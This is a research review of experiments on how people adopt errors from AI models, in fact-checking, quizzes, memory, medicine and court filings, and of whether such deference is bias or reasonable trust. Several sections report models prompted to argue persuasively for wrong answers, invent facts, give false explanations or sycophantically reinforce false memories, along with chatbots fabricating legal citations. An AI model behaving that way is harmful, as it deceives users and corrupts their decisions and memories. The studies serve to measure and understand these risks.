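An error in a fact-check can make people doubt a true report or believe a false one. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 40 real political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 people in the US. Some participants also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, and others saw fact-checks written by people. The errors in the ChatGPT fact-checks were its own, not planted by the researchers. ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it called 3 true and 4 false, and was unsure about 13.

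The main measure was discernment, the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false headlines they believed. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 points. ChatGPT's fact-checks made no significant difference, even though they identified most of the false headlines. But compared with people who saw no fact-checks, those who had to see ChatGPT's were 12.75 points less likely to believe the true headlines it had called false. They were also 9.12 points more likely to believe the false headlines it was unsure about, though there were only two of these.

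In another group, people could decide for each headline whether to open the fact-check. They were 29 percentage points more likely to believe false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false when they opened the fact-check than when they didn't. The fact-check was probably not the only cause, since people may have opened it mostly for headlines they already found plausible. An experiment that lets people choose therefore needs a comparison group, and a rate among those who consulted the model can be misleading.

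ChatGPT's fact-checks gave reasons as well as a verdict. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024), Valdemar Danry and colleagues tested the effect of adding reasons. Participants judged news headlines or trivia statements after an AI system had labelled each one true or false, either with no explanation or with one that began with "because". False explanations persuaded people more than honest ones, and they increased belief in false headlines more than a wrong label alone did. One possible reason is that a writer who invents reasons can choose the most convincing ones, while an honest writer is limited to the facts.

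Explanations in Danry's experiment were still less convincing when they did not logically support the label. Moral advice seems to follow the same pattern. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's advice when it came with bad justifications. So people notice some faults in an argument, but this does not protect them from a wrong answer whose argument looks sound.

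### When people resist

A user may become harder to mislead after catching a chatbot in several mistakes. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), with four preregistered experiments in which people received advice five times in a row. In the third, 420 students answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then received advice on five of them from an assistant based on GPT-4.5. The assistant's first four answers were either all right or all wrong, and some students learned the correct answer after each one.

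On the fifth question, the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers chose a question that each student had already answered correctly with high confidence (95 per cent on average). Some students discussed it with the assistant, and others saw only a one-line statement of the supposedly correct answer. The table shows how many ended up choosing the wrong answer. It includes all students because everyone received the advice.

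| First four answers | Feedback after each answer | Adopted the error after a chat | Adopted the error after one line |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right | Yes | 67% | 25% |
| All wrong | Yes | 21% | 6% |
| All right | No | 38% | 19% |
| All wrong | No | 48% | 16% |

Students who knew that the assistant had been wrong four times mostly resisted it. Among students who got no feedback, those given four wrong answers resisted it no more than those given four right ones. The students' initial confidence suggests that only about 3 per cent would have switched by chance, so the assistant caused most of these errors.

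The chat was far more persuasive than the single line, at 42 per cent against 17 per cent overall. This effect is larger than the differences in credibility that Anderl's team found, but the comparison is less strict because the chat added arguments as well as a conversational form.

Conversation did help people recognise some errors, because an argument gives them something to test against what they know. During the first four questions, students without feedback who disagreed with the assistant switched to its answer 81 per cent of the time when it was right and 48 per cent when it was wrong. With the single line, students were no more likely to switch when the assistant was right (25 per cent) than when it was wrong (32 per cent).

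People who know little about a question have less to test an argument against. In the first experiment, the fifth question was one the students felt least sure about. Of the 24 students who had just seen the assistant give four right answers, 96 per cent accepted a false one. The sample is small, but the result fits the general pattern in all the experiments, in which people who were less confident at the start were easier to persuade.

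The fourth experiment compared an assistant based on GPT-5 with human advisors. Participants with feedback accepted false final answers from the model 63 per cent of the time and from a person 33 per cent. The human advisors wrote much shorter messages and often had to defend a position they did not hold, so differences in knowledge and effort may explain much of the gap.

Jones and colleagues told the models to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to invent information. An ordinary chatbot that makes a mistake might change its answer when the user objects, as many of the models in earlier experiments did. These rates are therefore better evidence of what a model can achieve when told to persuade than of what happens in everyday use.

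People can also resist a model's errors without such feedback. In Berger and colleagues' data, people adopted only a fifth of the wrong AI answers they disagreed with, perhaps because they had committed to their own answers first and because the AI gave only a label or a prediction in many of the tasks.

### From answers to actions

In all these experiments, adopting an error meant choosing or typing an answer. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) examined whether people act on a chatbot's advice in their own lives. Their trial had 2,302 participants, representative of the UK population. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, and a control group talked to it about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of the first group reported that they had followed its advice.

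In the control group, 59.5 per cent also reported following advice, so many of the suggestions may have been things people would have done anyway. People were more likely to follow the advice if the model had personal details about them (77.7 per cent against 73.6). Even among those with the most severe problems, 62 per cent reported following the advice.

This rate doesn't measure how often people adopt errors, because an automatic filter checked every message and replaced those that looked harmful before participants saw them. The researchers later reviewed the flagged messages by hand and found potentially harmful advice in only 0.09 per cent of all the model's messages. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one such message. The trial suggests that people would act on some bad advice, but for ethical reasons the researchers could not test this.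 The trial also relied on participants' own reports of what they had done. Following the advice brought no lasting improvement in well-being compared with talking about hobbies.

### Errors that outlast the conversation

An adopted error does more damage if the person keeps making it without the AI. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute tested whether people do this, using a simulated medical task of sorting images into two categories. Some participants had help from an AI system that consistently misclassified one type of image. They made that error more often than participants without help, and kept making it after the researchers removed the system.

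People can therefore learn a rule from an AI's mistakes as well as copy single answers. But the images were artificial and the task was new to the participants, so the AI's suggestions were much of what they had to learn from. The AI was a simple classifier, and the unaided phase came right after the aided one. A chatbot user who already has their own rule might be harder to mislead, or might forget the wrong rule within days.

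Errors can also enter a person's memory of an event. In an experiment by Samantha Chan and colleagues (2024), 200 people watched a video of a crime. Some then answered questions about it, five of which contained false details, through a survey, a chatbot with a fixed script, or a chatbot based on an LLM. A control group skipped this step. The LLM had instructions to agree with people's answers and reinforce them, so it acted much like the sycophantic chatbots in other experiments.

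People interviewed by the LLM formed over three times as many false memories as the control group and 1.7 times as many as those who took the survey. The LLM misled them on 36 per cent of the critical questions. A week later, they had about as many false memories as before and were still more confident in them than the control group was. The survey contained the same false details, so leading questions account for part of the effect. The LLM's agreement with their answers is a likely reason for the rest.

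Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference when the false details came from the chatbot's own statements. Their 180 participants read an article, and some then either read an honest or misleading summary of it or discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot. The misleading chatbot produced more false memories than the misleading summary did.

These memory experiments are the closest evidence that errors from a conversation with an LLM can last, but none tested people more than a week later. Shaw and Nave, Marcoccia and colleagues, and Jones and colleagues all tested people in a single session, so it is unknown how many of the wrong answers people would have remembered later. Such errors could persist through source confusion, which Zindulka and colleagues found after a week.

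### Why the rates differ

Separate teams using different models and tasks have replicated the basic finding that people make more mistakes when an AI gives them a wrong answer than when they work alone. Shaw and Nave found this in all three of their experiments, and Marcoccia's team found the drop in "I don't know" answers in all five of theirs. Jones and colleagues first found the effect of feedback by comparing two experiments, then confirmed it by randomly assigning people to feedback.

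The evidence on lasting effects is more limited. Vicente and Matute replicated their result within one paper, but not with a chatbot, and the two studies of false memories come from overlapping teams. DeVerna's study of fact-checks used a model from 2023, and a newer model that can search the news would probably give uncertain answers much less often.

The size of the effect varies far more than its direction. The table includes two experiments described earlier, one by Kim and colleagues on medical questions and one by Berger and colleagues, because their designs differ from the others in useful ways.

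| Experiment | How people saw the advice | Share of the AI's answers that were wrong | Who is counted | Result when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | On request | About half | Those who consulted it | 80% adopted the error |
| The same | On request | About half | All users | About 42% consulted it and adopted the error |
| Shaw and Nave, with pay and feedback | On request | About half | Those who consulted it | 58% adopted the error |
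| Marcoccia and colleagues, experiment 3, no money at stake | On request | Nearly all | All users | 88% answered wrongly, against 40% without AI |
| Jones and colleagues, third experiment | In a chat with everyone | One in five or all | All users | 21% to 67% adopted the error |
| Kim and colleagues, no hedges | Shown to everyone | Half | All users | 67% answered wrongly, against 35% without AI |
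| DeVerna and colleagues, true headlines | Shown to everyone | 4 of 20, with 13 unsure | All users | Belief fell by 13 points |
| Berger and colleagues | Shown after their own answer | 23% | Those who had disagreed with the AI | 20% switched to the error |

An average of these results would have no clear meaning. Some include only people who asked for the advice, while others include everyone. On the puzzles and the medical questions, many people would have given the same wrong answer without AI, whereas Berger's figure excludes anyone who already agreed with the AI's answer. The questions also range from obscure film details to facts that people felt sure they knew. Even within one experiment by Jones and colleagues, the rate varied more than threefold with the assistant's record.

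Nor does an error adoption rate show how many errors people pick up in daily life, because that also depends on how often they consult the chatbot and how often it is wrong. If they consult it on a share *c* of questions, it is wrong on a share *e* of those, and they adopt a share *a* of its errors, then

share of questions that end in an adopted error = c × e × a.

With the figures from Shaw and Nave's first experiment, this is 0.53 × 0.5 × 0.80, or about 21 per cent. If the chatbot were wrong 5 per cent of the time and nothing else changed, the result would be about 2 per cent.

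In practice, the adoption rate would probably change too. When students in Jones's third experiment received feedback, they accepted a false answer three times as often from an assistant that had always been right as from one that had always been wrong. As chatbots become more accurate, their users may adopt fewer errors overall but be less likely to catch each remaining one.

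## Do trained professionals adopt a model's errors?

Professionals know more about their subject than the people who solved puzzles and answered quizzes in most experiments. That knowledge helps them check a model's answers, but it protects them only partly from its errors. Radiologists and physicians did worse when researchers gave them wrong suggestions than right ones, and the least experienced radiologists did worst. How often this happens at work is much less certain, because records from clinics and courts seldom show what a professional would have concluded alone.

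### Radiologists who saw wrong suggestions

The best evidence comes from medicine, and some of it dates from before doctors had LLM assistants. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that guides the next steps in a patient's care. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

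| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms right, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher. This group had practised for more than 15 years on average.

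The table does not show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because nobody rated the mammograms unaided. If the very experienced radiologists would have been right 65 per cent of the time alone, for example, the right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 17 points and the wrong ones lowered it by about 20. The 37-point gap in the table would then combine the two effects. A radiologist's wrong rating could also differ from the AI's wrong rating. The figures therefore give only an upper limit for the error adoption rate, about 80 per cent for the inexperienced group. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the simulated system erred far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings.

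Two smaller studies did include unaided readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans with and without an AI's marks. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless spot, inexperienced readers gave the lowest rating of suspicion 63 per cent of the time without the marks and 23 per cent with them. The figure fell from 60 to 47 per cent among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 per cent among very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, but the study suggests that long experience can sometimes remove the effect.

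An AI can also mislead professionals when it fails to mark a cancer. Sánchez describes a 2026 eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases. On the cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop may not apply to ordinary screening. The readers may have taken an unmarked image as reassurance, much as people seem to have trusted answers without hedges.

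Some of this deference has little to do with AI. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, physicians received the same wrong advice from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell about equally.

### Physicians who could choose whether to ask

The radiologists saw a suggestion whether they wanted one or not, but a doctor with a chatbot usually decides when to consult it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, tested this kind of voluntary use with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations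 for three cases.

Physicians given the altered recommendations scored an average of 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 per cent of cases for physicians given the altered recommendations and 90.5 per cent for the others.

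These scores include all the physicians, though only about 70 per cent in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The scores also seem to cover all six cases, although only three had errors. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, the gap there was about 28 points. If they also affected only the physicians who consulted ChatGPT, the gap among those physicians was about 40 points in the same cases. Making ChatGPT optional gave limited protection because most physicians consulted it, and those who did had no sign of which recommendations were wrong.

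The comparison group had good advice, so the trial does not show that flawed advice was worse than none. An earlier trial in Pakistan allows a rough comparison with having no advice. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians with AI training diagnosed similar written cases. Those with an LLM scored 71.4 per cent and those without one 42.6 per cent, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. If good advice raised scores as much in Qazi's trial, losing that benefit would explain nearly all of the 28-point gap between its groups. The errors may have cancelled the benefit of ChatGPT without pushing physicians far below their unaided level. But the two trials involved different physicians, and the higher scores in Qazi's trial suggest that its cases were easier or its physicians more able.

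As Sánchez points out, every physician in Qazi's trial had completed the training, so the trial cannot show whether training helps. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. The earlier trial has the same limitation, although its abstract presents the result as support for AI education. Sánchez also reviews a trial in which 50 physicians scored 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. The larger benefit in Pakistan could come from the training, but the physicians there also started from a much lower score and had more room to improve. A further trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tests training combined with a cue about how far to trust each recommendation.

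### Errors the models made themselves

Planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than a model's own mistakes, which may also cluster in cases that doctors find difficult. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in 158 admission records of patients with rare blood diseases at a Chinese hospital. Models were more likely to name the right disease when the admitting doctor had also been close to it (a correlation of 0.57). This may be partly because the models worked from those doctors' notes, and a doctor who does not suspect a disease may record fewer of the details that point to it. Either way, doctors are least able to catch a model's mistakes in the cases where it is most likely to make them.

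Yu's team then gave 28 physicians five of these cases each. The physicians recorded a diagnosis, answered again after seeing ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1, and gave a final answer after reading the model's reasoning. The two less experienced groups improved significantly after seeing the suggestions and no longer differed significantly from the blood specialists. The specialists, who had started from a high level, did not improve significantly.

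These gains depended on the right disease being among the ten suggestions. When it was missing, the odds that a physician's answer stayed the same or got worse were about 46 times as high. The confidence interval is wide, from 6 to 5,868, probably because hardly any physicians improved when the right disease wasn't listed. Reading the model's reasoning did not help.

The paper concludes that such outputs mislead physicians, but this result is weak evidence for that. The result combines unchanged answers with answers that got worse, so a physician who ignored a useless list is counted the same as one who abandoned a correct diagnosis for a wrong one. The physicians rated the model's help lower when its list lacked the right disease, but they gave these ratings after learning the true diagnosis, so the ratings do not show that anyone noticed the mistake in time.

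*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) has a better comparison. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and produced possible diagnoses, but the doctors could see these in only 140 of the 260. The other 120 show how often doctors would have reached the assistant's wrong diagnosis without seeing it.

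When doctors could see the assistant's leading suggestion, it was wrong in 51 consultations, and their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of these (57 per cent). When the suggestion was hidden, it was wrong in 47, and the first diagnosis matched it in 19 (40 per cent). More than two-thirds of the matches that look like adoption could therefore be coincidence. One reason is that the cases were difficult for both doctors and models. Another may be that the assistant could only hear the conversation, so a doctor who suspected the wrong disease and asked about it could lead the assistant to the same error.

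The adjusted gap between the two conditions was 17 points, with an interval from 3 points fewer matches to 37 more (p = 0.09). This may be a sign of over-reliance, but the estimate is too imprecise to count as a firm finding. The assistant was useful overall. After adjustment, doctors listed the correct diagnosis among up to three in 75 per cent of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62 per cent without it, although the unassisted doctors could not look anything up. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

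Doctors gained the most from the assistant on the hardest quarter of cases, at 44 points, and did about 8 points worse with it on the easiest quarter. A drop on easy cases would make sense, because a doctor who already has the right answer can only lose by changing it. But the researchers exaggerated the contrast by defining a hard case as one that the unassisted doctors in the same experiment got wrong. A case that those doctors missed by chance would count as hard, and the assisted doctors would then seem to have gained from the AI.

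### Doctors' notes in real clinics

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial in working hospitals that seems to contradict the simulations. The trial randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China to see a specialist after using a chatbot called PreA alone, after using it with help from staff, or without using it. PreA asked about symptoms and wrote a report with possible diagnoses and tests, which the specialist read for about 15 seconds. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who had used PreA alone and 4.4 minutes for those who had not used it.

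To find out whether the 111 specialists had simply adopted the reports, the researchers trained a classifier to tell the notes of assisted specialists from those of unassisted specialists. They trained it on two-thirds of a sample of 876 notes and tested it on the remaining third. Its F1 score was 0.57, no better than chance (p = 0.81).

F1 combines precision, the share of notes labelled "assisted" that really were assisted, with recall, the share of assisted notes that received the label. In the sample, 576 of the 876 notes came from assisted consultations. If the test notes had the same mix, tossing a coin for each would give a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.50, so

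F1 = 2 × 0.66 × 0.50 / (0.66 + 0.50) ≈ 0.57.

The classifier therefore did about as well as random guessing. Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence" that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

The test could have detected a widespread change, such as doctors copying the chatbot's phrases or favouring certain diagnoses, but not occasional errors. If 5 per cent of the reports contained a wrong diagnosis and specialists adopted half of these, about 14 of the 576 assisted notes would be wrong, each with a different disease, and each would read like an ordinary note. To prevent copying, the researchers also let specialists see the report only on the patient's phone, so the result is less informative about clinics where the report appears on the doctor's own screen.

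The diagnoses in the reports and the notes agreed in 67 per cent of cases. Specialists seldom contradicted the report, and most of the remaining notes were blank. This agreement could mean that PreA was usually right or that the specialists followed it. The researchers could have separated these explanations by generating hidden reports for patients in the control group, as Cusacovich and colleagues did with their assistant. The suggestions may have had some influence, since 63 of the 72 specialists who found PreA useful for decisions named its diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features.

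### Invented citations in court filings

Outside medicine, the most visible errors that professionals have adopted from models are citations of court cases that do not exist. In 2023, a judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for filing a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has since collected court decisions about such filings in a public database. According to the vendor Vaquill, the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. Lee (2026) reported in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that a separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases that month.

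Most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people who represented themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), so the total is weaker evidence about lawyers than it seems. The total also includes only filings that came to a court's attention. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, an accusation alone is generally not enough for inclusion, and the database does not cover all the fake citations in court documents.

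Even a complete list of the errors that courts caught would not give an adoption rate, because

errors caught = errors received × share adopted × share of those caught.

The share of lawyers who adopt a chatbot's invented case cannot be calculated from the database, because lawyers who notice the invention and delete it leave no public record. Suppose that chatbots give 1,000 lawyers an invented case, 5 per cent of them file it, and courts catch a fifth of those filings. The database gains 10 entries. It would also gain 10 if only 20 lawyers received an invented case, 100 per cent of them filed it, and courts caught half.

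Growth in the count is just as hard to interpret. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reports a rise from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in December. The total more than tripled again by the following October. According to the article, better detection is unlikely to explain the rise, because it would also have uncovered more cases from earlier years. But judges who now check every citation do not usually go back to old filings, so better detection could still explain part of the rise. Lawyers also use AI more. Hicks cites a survey in which 96 per cent of summer associates at law firms used it at work in 2026, up from 80 per cent a year earlier.

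Specialised legal software reduces the problem. But according to a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), even research tools that retrieve real documents before answering give false information in 17 to 33 per cent of their answers. That rate does not measure how much of the false information lawyers file.

### Ease of checking, training and time

A lawyer can check whether a case exists by looking it up, but these filings show that some lawyers don't. Checking whether a real case supports the argument takes more work, and courts may miss unsupported arguments more often than invented cases. The database probably overrepresents the mistakes that are easiest to prove.

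Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when it points to a spot on an image, because the doctor can look at the spot and decide. A diagnosis is harder to check because checking it takes much the same reasoning as making it. No study has tested this idea directly, and the false marks on the brain scans show that inexperienced readers can be misled even when the evidence is in front of them. Explanations from the AI do not reliably make checking easier. Step-by-step reasoning seemed to help the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, but it brought no significant further gain to the physicians in Yu and colleagues' study.

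For *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked consultants at Boston Consulting Group to recommend which of a company's brands to develop. Spreadsheet figures suggested one answer, but details in interview notes pointed to another, and GPT-4 tended to choose wrongly. About 84 per cent of consultants without AI chose correctly, compared with 70 per cent of those with GPT-4 and 60 per cent of those who had also received a short introduction to using it. A brief lesson in writing prompts may help people get more from a model without teaching them to doubt its answers. The result is limited to a 2023 model and a task the researchers chose because the model would fail at it.

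Time is the least studied of these conditions, as none of these experiments gave some professionals longer than others to check the same advice. Consultations took 11 per cent longer with the live assistant in Madrid and 29 per cent less time after PreA in China, but neither figure shows how much of that time doctors spent on checking. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, a 30-second limit hardly changed how often people followed wrong advice. People could solve those puzzles in their heads, but a doctor may need to examine the patient again and a lawyer may need to read a judgment, which would take longer than 30 seconds.

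## Is following a wrong answer a bias or reasonable trust?

Following a wrong answer can be reasonable, because users have to decide whether to accept an answer before they know if it is right. Suppose a chatbot is right on 95 of 100 questions about painting, and a user working alone would be right on 60. By accepting every answer, the user makes 5 mistakes instead of 40. Each of the 5 counts as over-reliance, even though accepting the chatbot's answers was sensible. To show a bias, researchers need evidence that people trusted the chatbot more than they had reason to, or that something unrelated to its accuracy swayed them.

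### An AI that was less accurate than promised

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) interpreted people's agreement with an AI as anchoring bias. In the first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class, using facts such as absences and weekly hours of study. They also saw an AI's prediction, which came from a simple statistical model, not an LLM.

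The workers first practised by guessing about 15 students, and learned the correct answer after each guess. The researchers told them that the AI was 85 per cent accurate, and chose practice cases where it was. The AI was only 66.5 per cent accurate on the data for the main test. The researchers then reversed eight of its correct predictions in the 36 test cases, so that it was right in 58 per cent of those cases.

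Workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each case and could not move on early. Rastogi's team expected extra time to weaken anchoring, based on a theory by Falk Lieder and colleagues called resource-rational anchoring. According to this theory, people stop adjusting from an anchor when the accuracy they would gain is no longer worth the time. This leaves their answers too close to the anchor, but it is a sensible use of limited time.

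Workers rejected 48 per cent of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25. This fits the theory, but the evidence is weak because each worker saw only two reversed predictions at each time limit, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase ran from 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points per second.

A second experiment, with 479 workers, used an AI that lacked three useful facts the workers could see. The AI was about 60 per cent accurate, but the researchers again told the workers it was 85 per cent accurate. The table shows how often each group was right.

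| Group | All cases | Cases where the AI was wrong and had low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, 18 seconds | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, 25 seconds when its confidence was low and 10 when it was high | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Rastogi and colleagues attribute workers' lower accuracy when the AI was wrong to anchoring bias. Workers who had 25 seconds for these cases did hardly better than those who had 18, unless they also saw that the AI's confidence was low.

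### Is a stated accuracy evidence?

Collins argues that following the AI's wrong answers was not a bias. The researchers had told the workers that the AI was 85 per cent accurate, and the practice cases had confirmed it. The workers were using the evidence they had, which the researchers had made misleading. They would have had to ignore the AI completely to lose nothing from its mistakes.

A short calculation supports him. Suppose a worker is right 62 per cent of the time and believes the AI is right 85 per cent of the time, with independent errors. The worker should expect only the AI to be right in 0.85 × 0.38, or 32 per cent, of cases, and only themselves to be right in 0.15 × 0.62, or 9 per cent. When the two disagree, the worker should therefore expect the AI to be right about 78 per cent of the time, and should usually give way.

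The AI was right in slightly less than half of such disagreements, judging by its accuracy, the unaided workers' accuracy and how often the two agreed. Workers who sided with it gained about as many right answers as they lost, which explains why all five groups scored between 61 and 62 per cent. Collins points out that the workers with AI did much better than the unaided group when the AI was right.

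He also observes that the groups that followed fewer of the AI's wrong predictions followed fewer of its right ones too. This problem is common but not inevitable, since people who received pay and feedback avoided it in Shaw and Nave's third puzzle experiment.

Collins's argument depends on the workers having reason to believe the researchers. People who often take part in experiments may have learned to expect some deception, and could sensibly discount the 85 per cent figure. But unless they dismissed the figure entirely, they still had reason to give the AI some weight.

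### How far to move towards an estimate

For numerical estimates, the formula for the best weight of advice shows how much a user should trust the model. If the user's and the model's errors are independent and average zero, with variances of 100 and 25, the best weight for the model's estimate is 100/(100 + 25), or 0.8. A user who gives it a weight of 0.75 therefore relies on it slightly too little.

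The cost of that small shortfall is negligible, but larger ones matter:

| Weight on the model | Variance of the final error |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignoring it) | 100 |
| 0.4 (typical in advice experiments) | 40 |
| 0.75 | 20.3 |
| 0.8 (best) | 20 |
| 1 (copying it) | 25 |

In this example, a user who copies the model without thinking does considerably better than one with the usual preference for their own opinion, even though copying would look like automation bias and the second user would look more cautious and responsible.

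Shared errors change the best weight. They occur when the user and the model have learned the same misconception, or when the model echoes the user. If *s* and *a* are the standard deviations of the user's and the model's errors, and *ρ* is the correlation between them, the best weight is

w = (s² − ρsa) / (s² + a² − 2ρsa).

With *s* = 10, *a* = 5 and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 75/75, or 1. Including the user's estimate then doesn't improve accuracy, because it has much the same errors as the model's, plus larger ones. If the two estimates are equally accurate, the best weight stays at 0.5, but averaging removes less of the error than it would if their errors were independent. Shared errors are therefore a reason to be less confident when a chatbot agrees, but not to give its estimate less weight.

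### How accurate a chatbot has to be

For questions with a right and a wrong answer, a similar calculation shows when access to a chatbot helps. In the first experiment by Shaw and Nave, access raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by about 15 when it was wrong. If the chatbot is right on a share *p* of questions, gains and losses balance when

25p = 15(1 − p), so p = 15/40 = 0.375.

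Access to the chatbot helps on average if it is right more than 37.5 per cent of the time. (The unrounded figures, 25.2 and 14.3 points, give 36 per cent.) The chatbot in the experiment was right about half the time, so access raised average accuracy from 46 to about 51 per cent. With a chatbot right 95 per cent of the time, the gain would be about 23 points.

The calculation assumes that people would consult and follow a more accurate chatbot just as often, and that they would find its natural errors as convincing as the planted ones. It also assumes that an extra right answer does as much good as an extra wrong one does harm. If each extra wrong answer did five times as much harm, the chatbot would have to be right 75 per cent of the time.

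The break-even point also depends on how well people do alone. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, it was about 31 per cent for participants without pay or feedback and about 53 per cent for those with both. The second group's figure was higher because they solved more puzzles unaided, so they had less to gain and more to lose from following the AI. Both figures are rough because the unaided scores come from one puzzle per person.

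Chatbots in everyday use are far above these thresholds on such puzzles. Shaw and Nave had to use hidden instructions to make GPT-4o give the wrong answers, and the leading models of late 2026 are much more capable. These models still get some questions wrong, such as those about obscure details from films, but most users encounter error rates far below 50 per cent. Habitually accepting a chatbot's answers can lead people to do badly in such an experiment and still serve them well outside it.

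### Evidence that people follow too little

People working with a more accurate AI tend to do worse than the AI alone. This suggests that they don't generally trust AI too much, since people who did would mostly copy it and lose little accuracy. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23.

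When the AI was more accurate than people, the two together did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations, but when people were more accurate, the two together did better than people alone by 0.46. Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate this. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and people with the AI 90 per cent. Vaccaro's team suggests that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

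Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents repeat the review for generative AI, covering 420 papers. People with AI again outperformed people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because few experiments also tested the AI alone.

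People may also make a good forecast worse by adjusting it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people were more willing to use an algorithm's forecasts if they could change them. Collins reanalysed the data for those who chose the algorithm. When people could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points, their changes made no difference to the error on average. When they could change 10 of the forecasts as much as they liked, their changes increased the error.

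Advice experiments measure under-reliance more directly. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 people. Participants moved their estimates 32 per cent of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37 per cent when it was neutral and 48 per cent when it suggested good advice. Even apparently good advisers therefore got slightly less than the 50 per cent weight that an adviser as accurate as the participant deserves.

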